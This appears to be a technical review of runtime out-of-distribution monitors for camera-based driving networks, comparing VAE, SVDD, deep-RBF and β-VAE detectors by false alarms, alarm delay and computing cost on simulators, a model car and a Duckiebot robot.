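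Kaur and colleagues made their calibration data independent by taking only one short clip from each recorded drive. This left 14 clips for one dataset, too few for finely graded p-values, and the false alarm rate was much lower than the chosen limit. They still used the same calibration clips for every input because using a new set each time would be too slow.

### Two hundred drives towards a stopped car

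In each test run, the car approached a stationary car from about 100 m away at an initial speed of 90 to 100 km/h. The rain started light and gradually increased. In 108 of the 200 runs it stayed within the training range, and in the other 92 it rose above 20. Both monitors raised an alarm in all 92, at every setting reported. They raised between 0 and 2 false alarms in the 108 normal runs.

The following table gives the setting with the fewest false alarms for each N. Where two settings tied, it gives the one with the shorter delay.

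| Monitor | N | False alarms in 108 runs | Mean delay (frames) | Median computing time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 5 | 0 | 19.8 | 18.7 ms |
| VAE | 10 | 0 | 18.7 | 37.4 ms |
| VAE | 20 | 0 | 18.5 | 75.2 ms |
| SVDD | 5 | 1 | 20.9 | 2.2 ms |
| SVDD | 10 | 0 | 17.8 | 2.2 ms |
| SVDD | 20 | 0 | 13.3 | 2.2 ms |

The mean delay ranged from 12.0 to 20.9 frames (0.6 to 1.04 s) across all settings. Cai and Koutsoukos describe it as below one second, but it exceeded one second in one setting.

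At 100 km/h, the car would travel 26 m during the VAE's delay of 18.7 frames and 18 m during the SVDD monitor's delay of 13.3 frames. These distances are upper limits, because the car is already braking when the rain becomes too heavy. In one normal run, it slowed from 97 km/h to a stop in 7 s. If it braked evenly, its speed after 2 s would be about 69 km/h, and it would then cover about 16 m during the VAE's delay, still a large part of the remaining distance.

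The test leaves some doubt about how well the monitors work. Cai and Koutsoukos searched for thresholds that kept the mean delay below 25 frames, and they mention no separate set of runs for this search, so the settings may suit these 200 runs better than new ones. Even without that problem, zero false alarms in 108 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.7% per run. They also stopped each simulation at the first alarm, so the results don't show how often a fallback would have prevented the crash.

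Kaur and colleagues later tested the VAE method on other CARLA drives, to which they had added weather effects with image-editing software. Its AUROC was 0.52 for fog, 0.53 for snow and 0.51 for night, all close to chance. They were comparing it with their own detector, CODiT, which scored between 0.97 and 1.00. The VAE method might have done better if its inventors had tuned it, but the result still makes it doubtful that success with simulated rain carries over to other weather.

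They also tested a camera that freezes and keeps sending the same picture. The VAE did poorly here too, because each frame looks normal by itself. CODiT examines clips of 16 frames. It alters a clip, for instance by reversing or shuffling the frames, and a network trained on normal driving has to recognise the alteration. Errors indicate an unfamiliar sequence. One p-value takes about 3 ms, and the driving tests used 20 per clip, so computing them one after another would take about 60 ms.

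### Waiting for frames and waiting for the processor

The perception network takes 3.9 ms per frame, and the control period is 50 ms. The perception network and the SVDD monitor take 6.1 ms when run in sequence on one processor. Replacing the SVDD monitor with the VAE at N = 10 raises the total to 41.3 ms, which fits but leaves little time for other software. At N = 20 the VAE alone takes 75.2 ms, so it can't keep up with the camera, although Cai and Koutsoukos call the method real-time. The jointly trained VAE with 20 samples can't keep up either. The delay of 18.5 frames at N = 20 was presumably measured with a simulator that waits for the monitor.

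The VAE takes about 3.7 ms per rebuilt image, whereas the SVDD monitor's time doesn't depend on N, because it processes only the newest frame and keeps the earlier p-values. The SVDD monitor stores only the network and 2,040 calibration scores, with no training images.

Computation again accounts for very little of the delay. With N = 10, the VAE's alarm comes 18.7 frames, or 933 ms, after the rain leaves the training range, and processing the last frame adds 37 ms. The SVDD monitor with N = 10 computes 17 times as fast as the VAE, but its alarm comes only about 80 ms sooner.

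Some of the delay comes from how the test measures it. The test starts counting when the rain setting passes 20, the top of the training range, but the setting rises by only 0.1 to 0.5 per frame. After 18 frames it is 2 to 9 points above that range, and the images may still look much like the training images.

A sudden downpour should trigger the alarm sooner, though not at once. If normal frames have p-values of 0.5, the SVDD monitor with a window of ten frames and a threshold of 14 would need five new frames to raise the alarm, even if each had the smallest p-value the standard formula allows, 1/2,041. A lower threshold would shorten the wait but cause more false alarms.

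The VAE's computing time is more of a problem for processor load than for alarm delay. At N = 10 the VAE keeps the processor busy for 75% of each control period, compared with 4% for the SVDD monitor and 8% for the perception network. These figures come from a desktop computer with a 16-core processor and an RTX 2080 graphics card. On a computer ten times slower, even the perception network and the SVDD monitor would take 61 ms to run one after the other and miss the 50 ms deadline. Cai and Koutsoukos don't report memory use. A VAE that runs only its encoder would avoid the computation needed to rebuild images, and researchers in Nanyang later tested such monitors on small computers.

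### Alarms on harmless novelty

In one of the normal runs, the car passed a speed limit sign that the VAE couldn't reconstruct well. The p-values dropped and the monitor's score rose, then fell again once the sign was out of view. The sign had no bearing on the distance to the car ahead. The SVDD monitor reacted less, which Cai and Koutsoukos attribute to its sliding window. They expect some such cases to remain even with a larger training set, because roads always contain something new.

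A second experiment shows the same problem on a larger scale. Cai and Koutsoukos placed the monitors beside a network that steers, accelerates and brakes a simulated car directly from camera images. An attacker painted two black lines on the road to mislead the network in a right-hand bend. In 105 runs with lines at different positions and angles, the monitors detected every attack, but the car crashed in only 69, so 36 alarms, about a third, were for lines that did not cause a crash.

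Cai and Koutsoukos report no false-alarm rate for this experiment, which also makes the perfect detection rate less impressive. They trained and calibrated the monitors on just 633 images from two kinds of weather, so the monitors could have flagged many ordinary scenes as anomalous too. The attacks targeted only the driving network, and Cai and Koutsoukos leave open whether an attacker could design lines that also fool the monitor.

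Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, show that unfamiliar conditions are not always dangerous, using a small network that balances a pole on a moving cart. They changed gravity and the length and mass of the pole. Under many of these changes, the cart moved very differently than it had in training, yet the network kept the pole upright. They propose a monitor that predicts the machine's path over the next few moments and raises an alarm if the path comes close to breaking a safety rule. This avoids alarms on harmless novelty, but the monitor assumes exact knowledge of the vehicle's state and of all obstacles. That assumption fails in the Vanderbilt braking system, because its perception network gets the distance to the obstacle wrong.

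Martingales don't solve this problem, because they only add up the scores they receive. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes a simulated change that lowered a classifier's accuracy by more than 10%. Only a small fraction of the conformal martingales detected it, even when the change came after a period of normal data.

### Sequential tests since 2020

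A martingale that runs from the start of a drive reacts slowly to late changes. The gambler loses most of the capital during normal driving and, after the change, has to win it back before it can reach the alarm threshold. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves that the delay can grow in proportion to the length of the normal period. *Testing randomness* (2019) describes the usual remedy, a version of CUSUM that compares the current capital with its lowest value since the last alarm, so earlier losses count for less. However, this version guarantees only a minimum average time between false alarms, so over a long enough run a false alarm is certain to occur.

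*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) keeps the stronger guarantee by dividing the starting capital among many gamblers who begin betting at different times. A gambler who begins just after the change has lost no capital on the normal inputs before it. After 4,000 to 8,000 normal inputs, this test detected changes two to five times faster than earlier conformal martingales. At 20 frames per second, 4,000 frames last only 200 s, so the improvement would matter on almost any drive. But the guarantees in both 2026 papers assume independent inputs, and consecutive video frames are not independent.

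Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, allow for correlation. Their monitor, DC-MMD, runs beside a network that predicts the paths of surrounding vehicles. It compares each prediction with what the vehicles then did, instead of looking for unfamiliar images, and receives one error value per time step.

In normal traffic these errors alternate between a low and a high level. Guo and Su estimate that the chance of switching at each step is 0.15 in steady motorway traffic and 0.91 among crowds of pedestrians. A detector that treated every high error as an anomaly would raise constant alarms in a busy street. DC-MMD therefore works with pairs of consecutive errors, whose distribution also changes when the errors start to switch more or less often. It collects the pairs in blocks of 50 steps and measures how far each block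 departs from normal driving with the maximum mean discrepancy D:

D² = mean k(X, X′) + mean k(Y, Y′) − 2 · mean k(X, Y).

X and X′ are pairs from the block, Y and Y′ are pairs from normal driving, and k is a similarity that is 1 for identical pairs and approaches 0 for very different ones. If the block resembles normal driving, the terms nearly cancel. A CUSUM then adds up D minus a small constant and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold b. Guo and Su show that the average time to a false alarm grows exponentially with b, while their upper bound on the detection delay grows linearly. This result holds for correlated errors as long as they follow the assumed switching pattern.

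Guo and Su tested the monitor on recorded traffic from three datasets, after shifting the vehicles' paths by about half a metre on average, which raised the mean prediction error from 1.17 m to 2.89 m. At comparable false-alarm rates, DC-MMD's delay was 15 to 35% shorter than that of the best earlier sequential detector. In one comparison it was 17.5 steps instead of 26.9. That delay is hard to reconcile with an alarm that can come only at the end of a 50-step block, so the tested version may have used a sliding window, which they mention when they discuss cost.

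DC-MMD takes the same time per step however long it runs and however large the prediction network is. Guo and Su put this time in their fastest class, below 0.01 ms, but don't name the processor. It is negligible compared with the time either Vanderbilt monitor takes, because DC-MMD processes single numbers and needs no network of its own.

However, DC-MMD can't measure the full error of a prediction until the true paths are known. If the network predicts three seconds ahead, this means a three-second wait, which the reported delays don't appear to include. Emergency braking rarely allows that much time, whereas an image monitor can raise its alarm before the first bad estimate has any effect.

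## One network compared with two on a model car (Vanderbilt, 2021)

Burruss and colleagues tested directly whether one network can replace a controller and a separate monitor. They hypothesised that machines with small computers and short control periods need a single network, because a second one adds delay and takes up memory. They thought the decoder in MIT's single network required too much computation, so they used a deep-RBF network instead. It detected black lines laid across a model car's track slightly better than a separate VAE did, and took 44 ms per frame, compared with 118 ms for a controller and a VAE run in sequence. But much of this saving comes from comparing it with a computationally heavy VAE and from removing layers from the controller, rather than from building in the detector.

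### Prototypes and distances

Ordinary classifiers can be overconfident about unfamiliar images partly because they score each class with a weighted sum of features, and these sums keep growing as the features move away from the boundary between two classes. Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018) show this in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* with three groups of points on a plane. An ordinary network's confidence dropped only near the borders between the groups and stayed high in regions without training points.

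A deep-RBF network measures distances instead. RBF stands for radial basis function, a function whose value depends only on the distance from a given point. For each class k, the network learns a prototype W_k, which has one number for each feature. In the Vanderbilt version, the output for an image x with features f(x) is the squared distance

φ_k = ‖f(x) − W_k‖²,

and the class with the smallest φ wins. (All distances below are squared.)

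The convolutional layers and the prototypes learn together by minimising the SoftML loss, short for soft metric learning. For one training image of class y, it is

L = φ_y + Σ_{j≠y} ln(1 + exp(λ − φ_j)).

The term φ_y pulls the image's features towards the correct prototype. The sum pushes them away from the other prototypes until their distances are well above λ, a constant that the designer chooses. With λ = 5, a wrong prototype at a distance of 3 adds 2.1 to the loss, and one at a distance of 9 adds only 0.02. Without the sum, the network could bring the loss to zero by moving all images and prototypes to the same point, much like the collapse that can occur in the SVDD monitor. Burruss and colleagues print the loss with φ_y in place of φ_j inside the sum, which is presumably a misprint because it would leave the wrong prototypes out of the training.

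The same distances give the probability that an image belongs to none of the classes:

P(reject) = 1 / Π_j (1 + exp(λ − φ_j)).

Suppose there are three prototypes and λ = 5. An image at distances of 0.5, 9 and 12 from them is close to the first, so P(reject) = 1/(91.0 × 1.018 × 1.001) ≈ 0.01. For an image at distances of 9, 10 and 12, all three factors in the denominator are close to 1, so P(reject) ≈ 0.97.

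The probability of class k is exp(−φ_k) · (1 + exp(λ − φ_k)) · P(reject). In the example of the familiar image, the nearest class gets 0.60, and the other two get almost nothing. Together with the 0.01 for rejection this makes only 0.61, so these numbers aren't true probabilities, as Habib Zadeh and colleagues acknowledge. This matters for the alarm. If the software simply picks the largest number, it rejects every image whose nearest prototype is farther away than

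T = −ln[(√(1 + 4e^λ) − 1) / (2e^λ)],

which is 2.54 for λ = 5. At that distance P(reject) is at most 0.08. The rule therefore rejects many images that the formula itself rates as probably familiar. Burruss and colleagues ran into this problem, as their network rejected 25% of normal images under the simple rule. They then required P(reject) to reach 0.6. With λ = 5, this would move the limit from 2.54 to about 5.4, provided the other prototypes are far away.

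### Steering in steps of 6 degrees

The test vehicle, DeepNNCar, is a 1:10-scale radio-controlled car with a camera and a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer. Its front wheels turn between −30 and +30 degrees. A deep-RBF network can output only classes, so the researchers divided this range into ten classes of 6 degrees each. They then replaced the fully connected layers that follow the five convolutional layers in NVIDIA's DAVE-II network with the ten prototypes. They chose this shorter design because an RBF layer makes a network harder to train. The training set was 4,200 images from manual driving.

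If the car steers to the middle of the chosen range, rounding alone causes an error of up to 3 degrees. This may not matter on a model track. In *DeepPicar*, Bechtel, McEllhiney and colleagues (2017) ran DAVE-2 on an even smaller car that could steer only fully left, straight or fully right, and the car stayed on its track for more than 10 minutes at moderate speed. A full-size car on a motorway would need much finer control.

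More classes would give finer steering, but Burruss and colleagues expect a large number to make the detector too sensitive and a small number to make it not sensitive enough. They associate high sensitivity with false negatives and low sensitivity with false positives, which is the reverse of the usual relation. They report tests with ten classes only.

Another problem is that each nearby prototype lowers P(reject), because the formula multiplies one factor per prototype. With λ = 5, an image at a distance of 6 from one prototype and far from the other nine gets P(reject) = 0.73, which triggers an alarm. An image at a distance of 6 from all ten gets 0.04 and passes. Splitting the steering range more finely would probably place more prototypes close together, since a bend that calls for 10 degrees looks much like one that calls for 13. With a fixed threshold of 0.6, the detector could then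 miss more anomalies, so a designer who changes the number of classes has to set the threshold again.

Like the MIT network, the deep-RBF network steers somewhat less accurately than an ordinary one. Burruss and colleagues gave an ordinary DAVE-II the same ten steering ranges as classes and ran both networks on 908 normal images. On average across the ranges, the ordinary network matched the human driver's range about 85% of the time and the deep-RBF network about 78%. In the worst range, the figures were 73% and 52%. Almost all the errors were off by one range, which may be why the researchers don't discuss the difference.

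A more flexible distance might recover some of this accuracy. In tests on handwritten digits, Habib Zadeh and colleagues reached 98.35% accuracy with the SoftML loss and the plain squared distance that the Vanderbilt group later used, while an ordinary network reached 99.06%. Their best version reached 99.23%. It learns two directions in feature space for each class and adds up the absolute deviations along them.

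### Black lines on the track

For the driving test, the researchers laid a black line across the track at four places: in a left bend, in a right bend, and on the straights leading into each. They varied the angle of the line and let each network drive towards it 12 times at 0.5 m/s. The ordinary DAVE-II left the track in 8 runs and got past the line in 4. The deep-RBF network left the track in 2 runs, got past the line in 3, and stopped the car safely in 7.

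If both networks were equally likely to leave the track, a difference this large would occur by chance in only about 4% of such experiments, so the rejection probably helped. However, the ordinary network had no monitor, so the car couldn't stop itself when that network was driving. A separate VAE that could stop the car might have done just as well, but the researchers didn't try one on the track.

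The Vanderbilt researchers compared the deep-RBF network with a VAE on 1,028 images recorded over two runs around the track, 908 normal and 120 with a black line. The VAE learned from the same training images as the deep-RBF network and used its reconstruction error as the anomaly score. The reported precision and recall imply the following counts.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Lines detected (of 120) | False alarms (on 908 normal images) |
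|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-RBF network | 96.4% | 90.8% | 109 | 4 |
| VAE | 88.5% | 90.0% | 108 | 14 |

The deep-RBF network detected one more image with a line and raised ten fewer false alarms. Successive frames from the same run look alike, so a single awkward stretch of track could account for the difference in false alarms. The researchers also chose the threshold of 0.6 after looking at the rejection probabilities for these same images, which biases the comparison in favor of the deep-RBF network. They don't explain how they set the VAE's threshold. Reporting an AUROC for each detector would have allowed a comparison that didn't depend on the choice of thresholds.

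Four false alarms in 908 images is a low rate, but the car stops after a single alarm. At ten frames per second, evenly spread false alarms would stop it two or three times a minute, so this detector too would need to gather evidence over several frames. Burruss and colleagues say they detected the attack within 44 ms, but that is only the computing time for one frame. They didn't measure how far the car travelled between the line coming into view and the alarm.

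Many of the lines were harmless. The ordinary network chose a steering range more than one step away from the correct one for half of the images, presumably half of the 120 with a line, since it made no such errors on the normal ones. It tended to steer sharply left even when the line led to the right. The deep-RBF network rejected every image on which it made an error this large, so the 11 lines it missed seem to have left its steering nearly correct, and its recall on dangerous images may be better than 90.8%.

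These results cover one kind of anomaly, a dark line on a plain track under indoor lighting. The monitors that Cai and Koutsoukos tested in 2020 also detected every painted line, so such lines may be easy to detect. The attack also wasn't designed to fool the detector. When Habib Zadeh and colleagues let attackers use a digit classifier's gradients, the outcome depended on the classifier's training. A repeated gradient attack succeeded for an average of 4.9 of the nine wrong digits against a SoftML network with a lenient threshold, compared with 1.0 against an ordinary network. However, it had to change the images more than three times as much for the SoftML network. Training the SoftML network with noisy images and using a stricter threshold reduced the average to 0.09. Burruss and colleagues don't mention training with noise.

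The researchers also tested whether prototypes protect a network from poisoned training data. They added a yellow sticky note to pictures of various German traffic signs and relabelled them as 80 km/h signs, so that an attacker could later make any sign pass for an 80 km/h sign by adding a note. With 35% of the class poisoned, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time on ResNet20, an ordinary image classifier, and almost never on a deep-RBF version of it. It reached 30% on the deep-RBF version when 53% of the class was poisoned, and at 70% both networks failed. The distance to the prototype also separated poisoned from clean training images, with an AUROC of 1.0 until the poisoned share reached 43%. This is useful during training but doesn't affect the resources a detector needs in the car.

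### A saving of 63% or of 5%

The researchers measured time and memory on a desktop computer with a 16-core processor and four Titan Xp graphics cards. The deep-RBF network took 44 ms per frame and used 1.1 GB. DAVE-II took 65.4 ms and used 2.0 GB, and the VAE took 53 ms and used 3.6 GB. The reported 62.8% reduction in time is relative to the sum of the DAVE-II and VAE times, 118.4 ms. The reduction is 33% if DAVE-II and the VAE run in parallel, and 17% relative to the VAE alone.

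The deep-RBF network was also 21 ms faster than DAVE-II, which only steers. Adding a detector can't speed up a controller, and the researchers attribute this part of the gain to the smaller number of operations after the convolutional layers. An ordinary steering network without the fully connected layers should then be just as fast, so a fair comparison would pair the separate monitor with that network. The table below assumes that such a shortened DAVE-II takes 44 ms. Its last row replaces the VAE with the SVDD monitor from the braking tests, which took 2.2 ms on a different desktop.

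| Pair of networks | Order | Time for the pair | Saving with one network (44 ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-II and VAE | in sequence | 118.4 ms | 63% |
| DAVE-II and VAE | in parallel | 65.4 ms | 33% |
| Shortened DAVE-II and VAE | in sequence | 97 ms | 55% |
| Shortened DAVE-II and VAE | in parallel | 53 ms | 17% |
| Shortened DAVE-II and SVDD monitor | in sequence | 46.2 ms | 5% |

The saving in time would disappear if the light monitor ran in parallel. The large figure in the first row therefore mainly reflects how slow a VAE is when it rebuilds the whole image. A designer who wants to save time can also choose a smaller monitor and leave the controller as it is.

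The deep-RBF layer itself takes almost no computation, less than any separate monitor that starts from the raw image. If the convolutional layers produce 1,152 features, as they do in DAVE-2, computing ten squared distances takes about 11,500 multiplications, roughly 0.04% of the work in a network with about 27 million connections. An ordinary output layer with ten classes would need just as many multiplications.

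### Desktop figures and the car's own computer

The desktop measurements are a poor guide to running times on the car. Bechtel and colleagues timed DAVE-2 on a Raspberry Pi 3, the same type of board that DeepNNCar carries. Using only the board's four processor cores, the network took 18.5 ms per frame on average and 19.3 ms at most. The Vanderbilt desktop, with four graphics cards, took 3.5 times as long for what should be nearly the same network.

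The memory figures are just as puzzling, because a Raspberry Pi 3 has 1 GB in total, less than the 1.1 GB measured for the deep-RBF network that drove the car. DAVE-2's 250,000 parameters take up about 1 MB at four bytes each, so the software around the networks, such as the deep-learning library, must use most of the reported memory. Two networks running in one program could share much of that software, so the apparent 80% saving, from 5.6 GB to 1.1 GB, could be much smaller on the car.

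Part of the difference may come from a larger copy of DAVE-2. Bechtel and colleagues found that an open-source version contains an extra fully connected layer with about 1.3 million parameters, and they removed it. The Vanderbilt controller may have contained the same layer, because the Vanderbilt VAE has a layer of 1,164 neurons, which would have 1.3 million parameters if it read 1,152 features. Even with that extra layer, the fully connected layers would account for only about 5% of the network's multiplications, assuming images of 66 by 200 pixels, the size the Vanderbilt group had used on this car before. Yet removing the fully connected layers reduced the measured time by a third, so much of that time was probably overhead that has little to do with network size.

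The DeepPicar tests also suggest how much a second network would slow the controller on the Pi. When two copies of DAVE-2 ran side by side on two cores each, both slowed by about 4 ms, or 13%, to roughly 35 ms. One copy using all four cores needed about 23 ms, including the time to capture and shrink the image. A monitor as large as the controller would therefore delay the steering command by about 12 ms, and a VAE with a decoder would probably delay it more. Programs that constantly wrote to memory on the other three cores slowed the network far more, by a factor of up to 11.6. These measurements are old, but *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) still calls DeepPicar the reference study for running such networks in real time on low-cost hardware.

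The Vanderbilt group had run extra safety software on DeepNNCar two years earlier. In *Augmenting Learning Components for Safety in Resource Constrained Autonomous Robots*, Ramakrishna, Dubey and colleagues (2019) combined the steering network with a lane detector and a program that weighted their two commands. A control cycle took about 80 ms with the steering network alone and about 130 ms with everything running. On their track, the car had to react at least 9 cm before a bend, so they limited its speed to 0.09 m divided by the cycle time. This gives a limit of 1.1 m/s with the steering network alone and 0.7 m/s with everything running.

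At the 0.5 m/s of the 2021 trials, the same rule would allow a 180 ms cycle. If the rule also held on the 2021 track, the steering network left about 100 ms for a separate monitor. Heat was a more pressing problem in 2019. The additional work pushed the Raspberry Pi past 70 °C, where it lowers its clock speed, and the researchers had to move some tasks to other computers over Wi-Fi. This lengthened the control cycle, so the car had to drive more slowly. For a car like this, a single network may therefore help more by reducing processor load than by saving milliseconds on each frame.

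### An experiment that would separate the causes

The 2021 comparison changed several things at once. The single network had a distance-based output and a built-in detector, but it also had fewer layers and coarser steering than the timed DAVE-II, and the separate detector it was compared with was computationally heavy. A clearer test would keep the same five convolutional layers and attach three different outputs directly to them: a continuous steering value, ten ordinary classes, and ten prototypes. Comparing the continuous output with the ordinary classes would show the effect of steering in steps, and comparing the ordinary classes with the prototypes would show the effect of the distance layer.

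Each controller would then need a detector. The prototypes already provide one, and the other two controllers could use a VAE, a small monitor such as deep SVDD, or a distance formula applied to their convolutional features. The researchers would set every threshold on separate normal drives so that all the detectors have the same false-alarm rate, then test them on glare, shadows, obstacles and faulty cameras as well as black lines. They would run everything on the Raspberry Pi and record when the steering command and the detector's result are ready, including the slowest cases, along with peak memory and temperature.

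On the track, every detector would have to trigger the same stop. Twelve runs each wouldn't be enough to rank the detectors. It would take nearly 400 runs with each to reliably distinguish a detector that lets the car leave the track in 17% of runs from one that does so in 25%. Most of the comparison would therefore have to use recorded drives, with track runs used to check that alarms come early enough for the car to stop.

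### Distance-based layers since 2021

The master's thesis behind the Vanderbilt paper, *Enhancing the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Against Security Threats*, argues that deep-RBF networks should replace traditional classifiers in machines of this kind. Its evidence is tests against several further attacks and a deep-RBF version of InceptionV3, a large image classifier. The car tests don't support such a general recommendation, because they covered only one track and one kind of anomaly, and the steering became less accurate.

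Control engineers also often use RBF networks to estimate what their model of a machine leaves out, such as external disturbances (*Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, 2026). These networks are small and fast. In *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026), an RBF network that controls a vehicle's speed took 0.03 ms per step, while a controller that plans ahead with a model of the vehicle took 1.81 ms. Each unit in a typical RBF network responds strongly only to inputs near its centre, so an engineer could treat a weak response from all units as a sign of an unfamiliar state, with almost no extra computation. This check would cover only the few quantities that the network receives, not the camera image.

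An RBF network can also serve as an added detector instead of an output layer. In *FADER*, Crecchi, Melis and colleagues (2021) use RBF networks to detect images that an attacker has altered, and fix the number of prototypes to limit the computation needed at run time. The original classifier keeps its output, so a steering network with such a detector could keep its continuous output.

The most informative later test is in image classification. In *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Khanna, Ling and colleagues (2025) stacked several RBF layers on top of large pretrained networks, whose features they left unchanged. Simple stacking fails because the network tends to learn no centres for one class and represents it with zeros. Images far from every centre also produce zeros, so the network confidently assigns them to that class. The researchers prevented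 this with a factor that carries a weak response in one layer forward to all later layers.

With this correction, the RBF layers detected unfamiliar images better than an ordinary classifier's confidence did in all 16 comparisons on the same features. But a variant of the Mahalanobis distance, computed from those features without any RBF layer, outperformed the RBF layers in 14 of the 16. In one of the harder comparisons, with 1,000 known classes and similar-looking unfamiliar images, the AUROC was 0.68 for the ordinary confidence, 0.79 for the RBF layers and 0.84 for the Mahalanobis variant. If this held for steering networks, a designer could add a detector that computes distances from the finished controller's features, and keep the controller and its continuous steering output unchanged.

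It is uncertain whether the distance formulas would work as well with DAVE-II. Khanna and colleagues suspect that the formulas did well because the pretrained networks had learned general features from very large image collections. A network trained for one narrow task may give unfamiliar images nearly the same features as familiar ones (feature collapse), as Li and colleagues' classifier did with dogs. DAVE-II learned from 4,200 images of model tracks, so the Vanderbilt prototypes are as exposed to this risk as any formula that uses its features.

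## A separate monitor on small robot computers (Nanyang, 2021 and 2022)

The Vanderbilt researchers timed their separate monitors on desktop computers. Researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore ran one on a Raspberry Pi aboard a moving robot. In every run, the monitor flagged at least one image taken before the robot reached the obstacle, but in one of the eight runs the result came too late to prevent a collision. The group then worked on reducing the computing resources such monitors need, and today's small boards are fast enough for many of them. However, some of these reductions also lower accuracy, and running times still vary a lot when other software uses the same board.

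### An emergency stop on a Raspberry Pi

In *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform* (2021), Yuhas, Feng and colleagues ran a monitor on a Duckiebot, a small two-wheeled robot for teaching and research. The robot's Raspberry Pi 3B+ has four processor cores running at 1.4 GHz, and the monitor had no graphics processor or accelerator. The robot drove along its lane towards an obstacle 70 cm ahead, and the monitor had to stop it in time.

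The Pi was too weak to run a learned lane follower, so the researchers wrote a classical one. Five times a second, it shrinks the camera image, finds the edges of the white areas in the lower half, fits straight lines to them and works out a steering angle. The monitor therefore had no neural controller to protect, but the experiment still tests whether a monitor that shares a processor with other software can stop a robot in time.

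The monitor was a β-VAE, a VAE whose training multiplies the KL divergence by a constant β. With β above 1, the encoder has to store less information in its latent variables, and it tends to represent different properties of a scene, such as rain and brightness, in different variables. The anomaly score is the sum of the KL divergences of the most informative latent variables, so the robot needs only the encoder. The researchers trained the network on 2,350 images of real city streets and then briefly on 620 images of the robot's own track.

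A clear lane counted as normal and an obstacle in the lane as anomalous. The threshold was the 80th percentile of normal images' scores, and a single image scoring above it stopped the motors.

### Five alarms that came too late

In 40 runs, ten with each of four obstacles, the robot stopped 35 times and hit the obstacle 5 times. Its median stopping distance was 14.5 cm. In each of the five collisions, an image taken before the impact also scored above the threshold, but the robot hit the obstacle before the monitor had finished processing that image.

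The median check took 542 ms (the paper prints 542 seconds, evidently a slip). The camera delivered 30 images a second, and after each check the monitor took the newest one, so it skipped about 15 images out of 16. If an obstacle became recognisable just after a check began, the monitor could not detect it until it had finished that check and the next, a delay of up to 1.1 s if both took the median time. In the five collisions, the last two checks took between 0.6 and 1.3 s each, so the longest possible delay ranged from 1.3 s to 2.5 s.

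Yuhas and colleagues don't give the robot's speed, but it can be roughly estimated from their figures. The monitor made 288 checks in 40 runs, or about seven per run. If it made them all while the robot was moving, the robot took about 4 s to cover the 55 cm before a typical stop, a speed of 14 cm/s. At that speed, the robot would travel about 8 cm during a median check and about 19 cm during the slowest one listed, which is more than the median stopping distance.

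The researchers suspect that the operating system caused the very slow checks. The Pi ran ordinary Linux, which shares processor time among programs without guaranteeing when any of them will finish. A real-time kernel makes such delays rarer by letting urgent tasks interrupt nearly everything else. The researchers didn't repeat the test with one, so the cause is unconfirmed.

A real-time kernel also wouldn't make the computation any faster. *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (Feng, Ng and Easwaran, 2021) reports 230 ms per image for a similar β-VAE on the same type of board. On the Duckiebot the median was more than twice that, presumably because the camera, the lane follower and the messaging software were using the same four cores.

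Yuhas and colleagues simulated other thresholds with the recorded scores and found that a lower one would stop the robot earlier. It would also cause more false alarms. The 80th-percentile threshold already flags one normal image in five. If those flags came at random, a robot on an empty road would stop about every 3 s. The researchers report no runs without an obstacle, so the real rate is unknown.

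This lenient threshold makes the 87.5% success rate less impressive, because a monitor that flagged a fifth of all images at random would have raised an alarm within seven checks in 79% of runs. The stopping positions are better evidence that the monitor detected the obstacles. Of the 35 stops, 20 came within 20 cm of the obstacle, while random alarms would mostly have come earlier.

### How well the two detectors recognise anomalies

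The β-VAE detector comes from Ramakrishna and colleagues, who reached an F1 score of 96.98% in the CARLA simulator. They mixed up the formulas for precision and recall, but this doesn't affect F1, which is the harmonic mean of the two. For the detector's score, they chose the five latent variables whose KL divergence varied most across scenes with different amounts of rain and scenes with different brightness.

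One of the five responded mainly to rain and another mainly to brightness. The monitor can therefore indicate what has changed, which helps the vehicle choose a suitable fallback. On a road not in the training data, the overall score rose above its threshold while the rain and brightness scores stayed below theirs.

That accuracy may not carry over to other places, because a detector that learns what streets look like can flag ordinary scenes in a new city as anomalies. Feng and colleagues tested the β-VAE and the image-rebuilding VAE of Cai and Koutsoukos on driving scenes from another simulator, Synthia. Even with training images from the same simulator, neither exceeded an AUROC of 0.81 for rain or dangerous movements. The researchers also trained each VAE on one dataset and tested it on another, either simulated or real. Six of these eight tests gave an AUROC around or below 0.5, no better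 than chance.

Feng and colleagues therefore built a detector that looks at movement. It uses optical flow, which estimates how far each part of the image has moved between two frames. Distant buildings hardly move, so this removes most of the background. The detector computes six flow fields from seven frames, then passes the horizontal components to one encoder and the vertical components to another. Its score is the sum of all the KL divergences from both encoders.

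The monitor reached an AUROC between 0.980 and 0.992 when trained and tested on Synthia. Its AUROC dropped by at most 0.026 when it was trained on real streets and tested on the simulator, and by 0.053 to 0.064 when it was trained on the simulator and tested on real streets.

Dangerous movements, such as a car suddenly cutting in, were harder to detect without false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 95% of them, precision was 48%. It rose to 83% when the researchers changed the distance measure and compared the latent variables with a bell curve fitted to the training data instead of the standard bell curve.

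### Shrinking the image

In their 2022 work on design methods, Yuhas and colleagues tried to make both detectors faster without retraining every possible version. They used a genetic algorithm, which starts with a few random settings, combines the best ones, changes some at random and repeats. For the β-VAE, the settings were the image size, the method of shrinking the image, and whether it was in colour or greyscale. They searched small, medium and large images separately so that larger, more accurate versions couldn't eliminate the fast ones.

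Each version's rating was the harmonic mean of its AUROCs for rain and for brightness. This stops the search from choosing a detector that detects only one of the two well. With colour images of 26 by 26 pixels, for example, the AUROC was 0.823 for brightness but 0.5 for rain, which gives a rating of 0.62.

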